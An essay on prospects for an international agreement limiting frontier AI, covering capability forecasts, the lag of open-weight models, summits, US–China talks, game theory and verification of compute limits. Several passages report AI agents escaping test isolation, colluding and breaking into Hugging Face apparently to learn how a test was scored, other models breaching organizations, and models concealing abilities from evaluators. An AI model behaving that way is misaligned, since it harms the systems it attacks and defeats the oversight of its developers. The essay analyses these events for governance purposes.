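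Comparing individual models gives even more scattered results. In a table from Epoch AI (2026), DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023, although its developer used less than a sixth as much computing to train it. That implies that the computing needed to reach a given score fell at least 2.8-fold a year. But Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores slightly higher than Grok 4, from July 2025, with about an 86th of the computing. Epoch AI calls its computing figure for Grok 4 speculative, and the difference is probably due more to how much xAI, Grok's developer, chose to spend than to six months of progress in algorithms.

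A more direct way to measure the spread of AI is to see how far open-weight models lag behind the best models overall. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, or six months on a stricter test that required the open model to score higher. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025, so the lag is short but does not appear to be shrinking.

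Open models may also be further behind than they look. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, and that companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost half.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the best open model in mid-2026, GLM-5.2, trailed the leading closed models at cyberattacks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at cyberattacks when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months. GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into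 working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

Once someone has published a model's weights, no treaty can recall the copies. This is the strongest reason to expect agreement to get harder if the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as helping to make a pathogen. It matters less if the danger comes from whichever system is most advanced at the time. The leading companies also use better algorithms and spend more each year, so the number of governments that could restrain them might stay small.

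### Treaties compared with the forecasts

None of these forecasts gives the date after which an agreement becomes impossible. An automated coder might speed up AI research so much that negotiators could not keep up, or AGI might give one country such a large lead that it would have no reason to bargain. But talks could also continue after either milestone, or the spread of open models could make some measures ineffective long before then. The table assumes that each milestone is a deadline and shows what would follow.

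| Milestone | Median date | Time left from late 2026 | Past measures that took no longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | September 2027 | 10 months | Moscow–Washington hotline (8 months after the Cuban crisis) |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 | About 1½ years | The hotline |
| Automated coder (Lifland) | Mid-2030 | About 3½ years | The hotline; US safety rules for recombinant DNA (under 2 years) |
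| General AI (Metaculus) | November 2030 | About 4 years | Those two; Biological Weapons Convention (just under 4 years) |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | About 23 years | All of these; test ban (5 years), ozone treaty (13), Kyoto Protocol (18) |

If the short forecasts are right, a conventional treaty process is too slow. The only weapons treaty in the table that would fit within four years is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Even for that treaty, the table understates the time needed, because it took almost three more years to enter into force after governments began signing it.

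If governments started work on an AI agreement now and took as long as they did over ozone, they would finish in late 2039. Their chance of finishing before AGI would be about 80 percent based on the expert panel's forecasts, but below 25 percent based on those from Metaculus.

The value of waiting to learn more depends just as much on which forecast is used. If governments spent five years on research before starting the same 13-year process, their chance of finishing in time would fall only from about 80 to 71 percent on the panel's figures, which could be worth accepting for a better treaty. On the Metaculus figures, they would start talks a year after the date by which general AI had a 50 percent chance of existing.

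### Whether alarm will speed things up

Past treaties may be a poor guide to how long an AI agreement would take, because governments move faster when they are frightened. As AI becomes more capable, its dangers should become more obvious, and leaders might then accept within months agreements they now reject. AISI reports that two models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen and prompted international warnings to act.

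Public alarm has grown more slowly than people who follow AI closely expected. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review predicted that about 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6 percent, up from about 0.4. The AI Futures Project lists public attention as the biggest error in its earlier predictions, although it suspects that this survey question misses a real increase in concern.

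Forecasters also disagree about whether alarm about AI leads to regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute found that those who expected governments to restrict models early saw Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that dangerous abilities had already arrived, and pointed to enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected restrictions later argued that a company's voluntary restraint replaces government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a developer may release it.

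Alarm would also have to come early enough. If a closed model's new ability frightens governments and open models match it four to seven months later, even an agreement reached as quickly as the hotline would come too late to stop that ability from spreading. The hotline was also easy to agree on because neither side had to give up a weapon. Governments could save time by drafting terms and testing inspection methods before the scare, although there is less political pressure to do so then.

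## Attempts to coordinate on AI, 2023 to 2026

Alarm about AI has led to open letters, summits, company promises and talks between presidents. Much of this activity has been discussion without commitments. Some companies and governments have made voluntary pledges, which they can abandon without legal consequences. Binding duties are rare, and none yet sets a worldwide limit on how capable AI may become. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell there, but it mainly requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights and democracy and exempts national defence.

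### From a pause letter to a deadline

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold, but each company set its own threshold and judged its own compliance. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025.

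The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, with a deadline of the end of 2026. It called for limits that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" and that built on existing international frameworks and companies' own promises, so that all advanced developers would have to meet the same thresholds. The short text left governments to decide what the red lines should be.

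Governments therefore had about fifteen months to agree on the limits and arrange enforcement, far less time than the Biological Weapons Convention took. By early December 2026, no agreement of the kind the signatories wanted was close. But the signatories chose the deadline themselves, so missing it would not show that the opportunity has gone. Guterres's request in November allows governments another year.

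The United Nations has made more progress on talks about AI than on rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Two of the Dialogue's leaders, Costa Rican minister Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, describe the meeting in the Fortune article *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026). They report that 170 countries took part and found some common ground, and that the panel presented its first assessment of the evidence. They believe developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, but the Dialogue did not make this a duty. They also report that the scientists and diplomats still work separately. They want a formal link between the two groups before the next session in May 2027, and a fund so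 that poorer countries can attend.

Their model for the fund is the one that supports the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which began work in 1988, nine years before the Kyoto Protocol. A scientific panel can give negotiators a useful shared account of the danger, but it does not make them willing to act on it.

### After the July incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations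 during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). These pauses limited development, which the letters and summits had not done. But OpenAI imposed them on itself and can lift them at any time, and its competitors remained free to continue.

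On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists the three steps he proposed: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

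The two companies adopted the step that each could take alone. Outside evaluators may discover a danger sooner, but a company that lets them in can keep building just as fast. The second step would slow development, but it faces the collective action problem. Public agreement among rivals makes that step easier to discuss, though so far nobody has announced a limit on the pace of development or a way to verify one.

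On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what it calls superintelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", though no court can enforce it. An auditor who reports to the board might embarrass a reckless company, but the accord does not stop that company from training a larger model. It also includes no Chinese developer.

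### The Security Council briefing

Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The Council can impose duties on every country, but the United States and China can each veto them, and this meeting was only a briefing. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told members, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." Taken literally, that principle would rule out most early regulation, including the ozone treaty, which governments signed before scientists had explained the Antarctic hole. His remark better supports requiring developers to share what they know.

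A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, criticized the choice of speakers. Apart from the member states' representatives, the only speaker from outside the industry was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel. No women or civil society representatives spoke. The briefing did not cover discrimination by algorithms, threats to jobs, harm to young people's mental health or online violence against women, although people already suffer from them. The article also complains that the meeting focused on fixing the technology and neglected the economic system that has made a few companies so rich.

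The Council's mandate explains some of these gaps. It covers peace and security, and many members did not want the Council to take over the work of other UN agencies. The article accepts that the mandate prevented a broader discussion. It proposes an international body with its own experts and budget, which would also assess how AI affects people. The critic therefore wants more international control of frontier AI, and regrets that the Council did not take up the Finnish and Norwegian proposal, which includes compulsory risk assessments before release.

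Talk of extinction may crowd out attention to present harms, partly because time and money are limited. Diplomats who spend an hour on loss of control can't spend it on discrimination. But some measures would address both. Independent tests before release could look for bias as well as dangerous abilities, and a duty to report incidents would cover a failed benefits system as well as an escaped AI agent. The two sets of concerns compete much more directly over a general pause, which might prevent a catastrophe but would leave existing systems in use.

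Critics also suspect that warnings of catastrophe help the leading companies. The IPS Journal article points out that the executives now calling for a pause are also rushing to build more powerful systems. Calling a product dangerous advertises how powerful it is, and a large company can follow costly rules more easily than a new competitor can. The suspicion is reasonable and is a good reason not to let these companies write the rules. It doesn't show that the warnings are false, because a company can profit from a true warning. The executives face a collective action problem, which would lead even a sincere one to keep building while asking for a common rule. One useful test is whether a company supports rules that would restrict it at least as much as its smaller rivals, such as a ceiling on the largest training runs.

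### American and Chinese talks up to September

The United States and China matter most to any limit on frontier AI, and their governments have talked about it more in 2026 than before. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, the two delegations discussed guardrails for the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting such models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This is the easiest part to agree on, since neither government wants terrorists to have these models.

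China and the US held their first formal dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited the White House on 24 September. The headline in The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts his call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. The two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another session in November, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the American one calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for it.

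If the July attack prompted the incident channel, governments agreed on it within eleven weeks, even faster than they agreed on the nuclear hotline after the Cuban crisis. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A nuclear launch is an obvious reason to call, but a company may take days to work out that its agents have escaped, as OpenAI did in July. Its government may also prefer that a rival never find out.

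Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Sharing test methods would be useful because governments that measure danger in the same way can later agree on a threshold. But sharing them would not impose any limits by itself, and six months after the Beijing summit, Bessent was still describing the exchange as something he expected.

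### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, the American state broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

Bessent described the understanding in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. Later in the interview he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would require a person to take part in every strike, while under the second a general could approve an offensive and leave software to choose each target. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat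 algoritmus*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, raises the same difficulty and notes that the American government has not said how much human involvement is enough.

China's account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to China's state news agency, Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and make sure it "remains under human control". Centrum.cz points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Only the American account, which China did not publish, includes a Chinese commitment about its armed forces, though the two accounts could be read as the same promise.

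In November 2024 Xi had agreed with Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. The new understanding covers far more military activity, but its terms are less certain. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both governments comply, it restricts how armies use AI, not how companies develop it.

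Militaries are meanwhile planning for more autonomy. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the US war secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the use of AI and drones, and that Congress has not passed two bills meant to preserve human judgment in war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies do. An army that values speed has a reason to treat human approval as a formality, especially if it suspects the other side does the same.

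On 20 November Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win. But nobody has said what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump and Xi also held the first three-way summit with President Putin, where they agreed to continue discussing nuclear risks. Reports of the Shenzhen meetings describe the presidents' conversations on AI but mention no separate session of the dialogue that both governments had promised for November.

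Military talks on older dangers are more concrete. American and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But their memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it. Officials have decades of experience recognising dangerous approaches by ships and aircraft, but no comparable experience with AI agents.

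### Why neither government wants to slow down

American officials say a pause would let China win. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said in September, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He added that American military strength would not matter if China pulled ahead. In November he said that foreign AI models, mostly Chinese, were behind AI-based attacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

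This is a strong argument against pausing alone if the lead matters as much as Bessent thinks, but it does not apply to a joint pause that both countries could verify. The United States would have to offer such a pause to find out whether China would refuse. Trump has other objections that would remain even if China agreed. He told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and told Fox News afterwards that he would accept reasonable rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also believes that "whoever wins SI wins" and that the United States leads by a lot. MacAskill and Moorhouse's bargain between rivals depends on neither being too sure of victory, so Trump's confidence makes it less attractive to Washington.

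Chinese leaders speak more warmly about safeguards, but their reported proposals do not include slower development. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that on 13 November the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for more dialogue and cooperation on AI and opposed treating too many issues as matters of security. He presumably counts the American restrictions on chips as an example. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, was blunter, claiming that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and is therefore committed to pushing ahead, according to NDTV Profit. Gao is not a minister, but like Bessent he argues that his own country must advance because the other might dominate.

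The two governments may also want guardrails for different reasons. Bessent said in May that China was interested because the United States was ahead. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, suspects that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Both could be right, because a country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader but loses from rules that freeze everyone where they are, which is why China refuses a ceiling on nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing would therefore find it hard to agree on whether an AI agreement should let the weaker side catch up.

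The chip controls show that the United States and China are competing and cooperating at the same time. On the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, an American rule took effect that further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China did not mention the controls in its account of the meeting. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted there, thinks Xi aimed "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If so, China may be using the dialogue to gain time while its own chip industry develops. Talks could still prevent a misunderstanding, even if neither side meant them to lead to a treaty.

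### Whether it takes a crisis

Some researchers think that governments will agree on AI only after something goes badly wrong. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, which Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published in March 2026, four months before the attack on Hugging Face. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain the largest AI companies because it hosts many of them. Rivals also cannot trust each other to limit military uses, and international institutions are weak. They infer that lasting rules may come only when inaction becomes more politically damaging than coordination.

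The crisis they have in mind might be a chain of AI failures that freezes financial markets, an autonomous weapon that crosses a red line and provokes a deadly response, or a failure that reveals how little control people have over a model. They argue that resistance could then collapse and cooperation that had seemed impossible could become feasible. The financial example has gained some official support since then. According to Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, the governor of the Bank of England warned G20 finance ministers that many institutions depend on the same few AI models and cloud providers, so an attacker who exploits one weakness could cause damage that spreads rapidly.

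This challenges the claim that the window is closing. If agreement is impossible now but becomes possible after a disaster, governments that fail to act this year have not necessarily missed an opportunity. The history of arms control gives this some support, since the hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis. The IPS Journal article also cites the International Energy Agency, which governments created soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

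The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of the theory. It was close to the third kind of crisis, a failure of control. Company pauses, calls from executives for a slower pace, a White House accord and an incident channel followed within three months, but none of these is a binding limit on development. Wilkinson and colleagues could answer that the damage was too slight to change what leaders wanted, but that would mean a crisis has to be considerably worse to be useful.

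The crisis also has to be survivable. Suppose each serious incident has a 20 percent chance of frightening governments into an effective agreement, a 2 percent chance of causing irreversible disaster, and otherwise changes nothing. If incidents kept coming, the chance of disaster arriving before agreement would be 2 in 22, or about 9 percent. Preparation that doubled the chance of agreement after each incident would cut this to 2 in 42, or just under 5 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that someone can accept the crisis theory and still have good reason to act early.

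Chatham House recommends that kind of preparation. Its researchers observe that governments in a crisis tend to use existing mechanisms rather than invent new ones, so they want officials to draft treaties in advance, connect technical experts in different countries and establish private diplomatic channels. The incident channel between the United States and China fits this advice if the two governments get it working before they need it.

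The theory is weakest at predicting how frightened governments would act. An attack that used a Chinese model could lead Washington to restrict all dangerous models or persuade Americans to race harder, which is how Bessent already responds to such attacks. A government that could not tell whether an attack came from an escaped AI agent or a foreign army might retaliate. Liao also predicts that AI mistakes will keep killing people until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider. He told VOA that people should work out how AI errors could start or escalate a war "before paying a terrible price".

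### Whether the chance is shrinking

The table covers the main attempts. A decision by one company can limit development for a time, even when strict proposals have no effect.

| Attempt | Form | Limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Public appeal | Six-month pause requested; no leading company complied |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Voluntary company pledges | Only when a company decides its own threshold requires it |
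| Red Lines call (September 2025) | Appeal for a binding agreement | Depends on limits that governments have not adopted |
| UN panel and dialogue (July 2026) | Scientific advice and talk | None |
| OpenAI's pauses (August and September 2026) | One company's decisions | Temporary |
| Amodei's steps (September 2026) | Proposal; two companies pledged to admit evaluators | None yet; the second step could slow development |
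| Security Council briefing (September 2026) | Talk | None |
| US–China dialogue and channel (September 2026) | Agreement to talk and to set up a channel | None |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary company pledges | None; covers controls and audits |
| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | Unwritten, described by one side | None; covers military use |

Willingness to talk has clearly grown in the past year. In September Trump told the UN that he would not rein AI in, but by late November he was promising joint guardrails and telling Fox News that both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Pressure at home may have contributed. KJZZ reports that the United States had suffered growing technology outages, that Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director, and that voters of both parties had opposed the unrestrained growth of data centres in the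 midterm elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said it could not wait until 2027. One member of Congress is far from a majority, but the change in Trump's language is evidence against a steadily closing window, even if his statements shift too easily for anyone to predict what he would sign.

The number of parties may also stay small for a while. Trump portrays the United States and China as the only serious competitors, and has said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforced that, more of the world's computing power would remain under one government that could limit it. The spread of open-weight models tends to increase the number of parties.

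Restraint is also becoming more expensive. Trump's objection about trillions of dollars will carry more weight as companies and pension funds invest more in AI. Meanwhile, China is building its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of the American chips it was allowed to buy and was probably many years behind. The longer that effort continues, the less leverage chip sales will give the United States in a negotiation.

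Chinese strategists seem to expect a political deadline as well. Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay describes a quiet consensus in Beijing that American hostility will return after Trump leaves office, if not sooner. China therefore wants to use his last two years to secure gains that his successors might keep. The priorities in that account are trade, investment and Taiwan, but the same reasoning would apply to AI. On this view, the two governments have until January 2029 to turn their presidents' personal understanding into an arrangement that officials can continue without them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text that defined a "major military operation" or specified which AI incidents each side must report would go further than anything they had published by then.

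## What an agreement on AI would require

If Trump and Xi sign an agreement limiting AI, each government will still need a reason to comply. Whether it has one depends on what it could gain by cheating and how far it trusts its rival. A simple two-player game separates these two factors.

### When restraint pays

Suppose two countries each choose between restraining AI development and racing. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both restrain development and 1 if both race. A country that restrains development while its rival races gets 0.

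Suppose first that racing while the rival restrains itself is worth 3. A country that thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from racing. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, and only distrust prevents it.

If racing alone is worth 5, a country can expect 1 + 4*p* from racing, where *p* is the probability that its rival shows restraint. That is always 1 more than it can expect from restraint. Even a country that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, so trust alone doesn't help.

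Verification can solve the first game by raising trust. Suppose a country thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival is complying, and inspectors would catch 80 percent of cheats without accusing an honest country. A clean report would raise that chance to 77 percent. Verification also lowers the trust a country needs, because a country that discovers cheating early can resume racing before it falls far behind. If early warning raised the payoff for showing restraint while the rival races from 0 to 0.5, restraint would be better whenever *p* was above one third.

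The second game requires a change in the payoffs. If a country that cheats has a 50 percent chance of being caught and penalized 4, the average payoff from racing alone is 3, as in the first game. Shared benefits can also work. If joint restraint also gave each country trade or technology worth 2, its payoff would be 6, and restraint would again be better whenever *p* was above one half.

The payoffs also depend on what leaders believe about AI. A leader who thinks that a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill everyone, including its makers, gains nothing by racing alone. If that leader values racing alone at 1, the same as a joint race, restraint is better whenever *p* is above one quarter. A leader who agrees with Trump that "whoever wins SI wins" might value racing alone at 10, and restoring the first game would then take an expected penalty of 7.

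### What to limit

Several groups have drafted agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Two later proposals are more detailed.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, recommends agreeing on aims and procedures first and negotiating separate protocols on particular problems later, starting with safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute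 (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction.

| | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Risk, in four tiers | Computing used for training, and some research |
| Who decides | A council, with a scientific commission to advise it | The United States and China at first, each with a veto |
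| Most advanced systems | A joint international laboratory may build them if the risk is tolerable | Nobody may build them until members lift the ban |
| States outside the frontier | Protocols on access to AI and shared income | Chips and supervised use, for members only |
| Duration | Rules change as risks and safety methods change | Unlimited |

Under the CIGI proposal, systems in the first tier, with negligible global risk, would need no common rules, and those in the second, with manageable risk, would need a licence. Only the joint laboratory could build systems in the third tier, so companies and countries would have no reason to neglect safety to beat one another. Nobody could build systems in the fourth tier until safety methods improved.

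To show how governments might choose an acceptable risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core typically has to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they know how a reactor's parts fail. Methods for estimating the risks of AI are still at an early stage, so Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest using the most cautious reasonable estimate. If reasonable estimates ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred, regulators would use one in a hundred. Much would then depend on whose estimates counted as reasonable.

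The MIRI draft limits computing instead. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. People could keep using existing models but not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas developers can count operations in advance. The 10<sup>24</sup> limit is low enough that DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, exceeded it about threefold.

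Governments could also limit only how people use AI. At the Security Council, Amodei asked countries to prohibit the use of AI to make biological weapons, according to Business Today's *'Poorly managed AI poses existential risk'*. Such rules are the easiest to accept because companies can keep building better models, but the rules do nothing about a model that escapes human control during training.

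A computing limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The MIRI team calculates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, would need two years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to track. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ around a million.

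An agreement also has to specify who can revise its limits. In the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only by consensus, so either country could block a permanently tighter limit even if the other thought it urgent. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a large majority of members can tighten a limit for everyone.

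### Finding hidden chips

Governments would need to know that declared data centres were doing only what their owners reported, and that nobody was running undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, examines both problems.

Counting chips addresses the second. If a manufacturer's records show that it sold 10,000 chips to a country that has declared only 9,000, inspectors know to look for the other 1,000. The MIRI draft would make owners register any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table gives the MIRI team's view of how easily inspectors could find clusters of different sizes. The training times use the team's assumptions about chip speed and treat larger clusters as equally efficient as smaller ones.

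| H100 chips | How easy to find | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A hidden cluster of a few hundred chips could therefore exceed the draft's ceiling within weeks or months, but would need many years for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Counting chips is a good defence against a secret project on the scale of the largest recent ones, but a weaker defence against smaller models, which become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

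### Checking what chips and models do

Counting chips does not show how they are being used, but inspectors can also measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic. With the algorithms of 2025, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slow cables between chips could prevent large-scale training while still letting a company serve its customers. The difference is less clear with some newer training methods, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does in ordinary use. Inspectors would also have to monitor continuously, since a centre with 100,000 chips could reach the ceiling in three hours.

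Independent evaluators test the model itself, for instance by checking whether it can break into a computer network. They can discover a dangerous ability that nobody intended, but only once the model is at least partly trained, and only if the developer gives them access to it. They also need proof that the company is using the same model it submitted. A model may have an ability that it doesn't show in a test, because the evaluators may not have found the best way to bring it out. Testing can itself be risky, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

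When Baker and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2025, the methods that rely on people were the closest to ready. Governments can protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies without inventing anything. It is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each of the three had a 40 percent chance of exposing a secret project, and those chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 78 percent. But the chances may not be independent, because a government that used a few trusted people at a military base might defeat all three.

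Technical methods could reveal more, but they still needed a good deal of research. For example, chips could keep a secure record of their work, or devices attached to them could copy the data they exchange. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job on trusted computers to see whether the results matched. Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could evade the mechanisms built into chips and the devices attached to them until researchers made substantial progress.

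In November 2025 Scher and colleagues thought good security features for chips would take another two to five years, and they could not point to any significant progress since an estimate from the previous year. Their range puts the features between late 2027 and late 2030. The later date coincides with the Metaculus median for general AI. An agreement that began before the features were ready would need inspectors in the data centres, or proof that the chips were switched off.

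Verification can also do harm. Inspectors might steal a company's models or learn military secrets, and whoever could switch off chips remotely would have great power over their owners. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Accidents and breaches

A company might lose control of a model even while obeying every rule, and other countries would need to know quickly. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a diplomatic forum on AI safety, recommends recording near misses, as aviation does (*AI race needs a brake pedal*, The Korea Times).

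An agreement would have to define an incident, perhaps as any case in which an AI system gains access to computers outside its test environment, and set a deadline for reporting it. It should also be lenient with companies that report promptly, since companies that expect punishment will delay reporting. Reports could omit the technical details that would help a rival repeat an attack.

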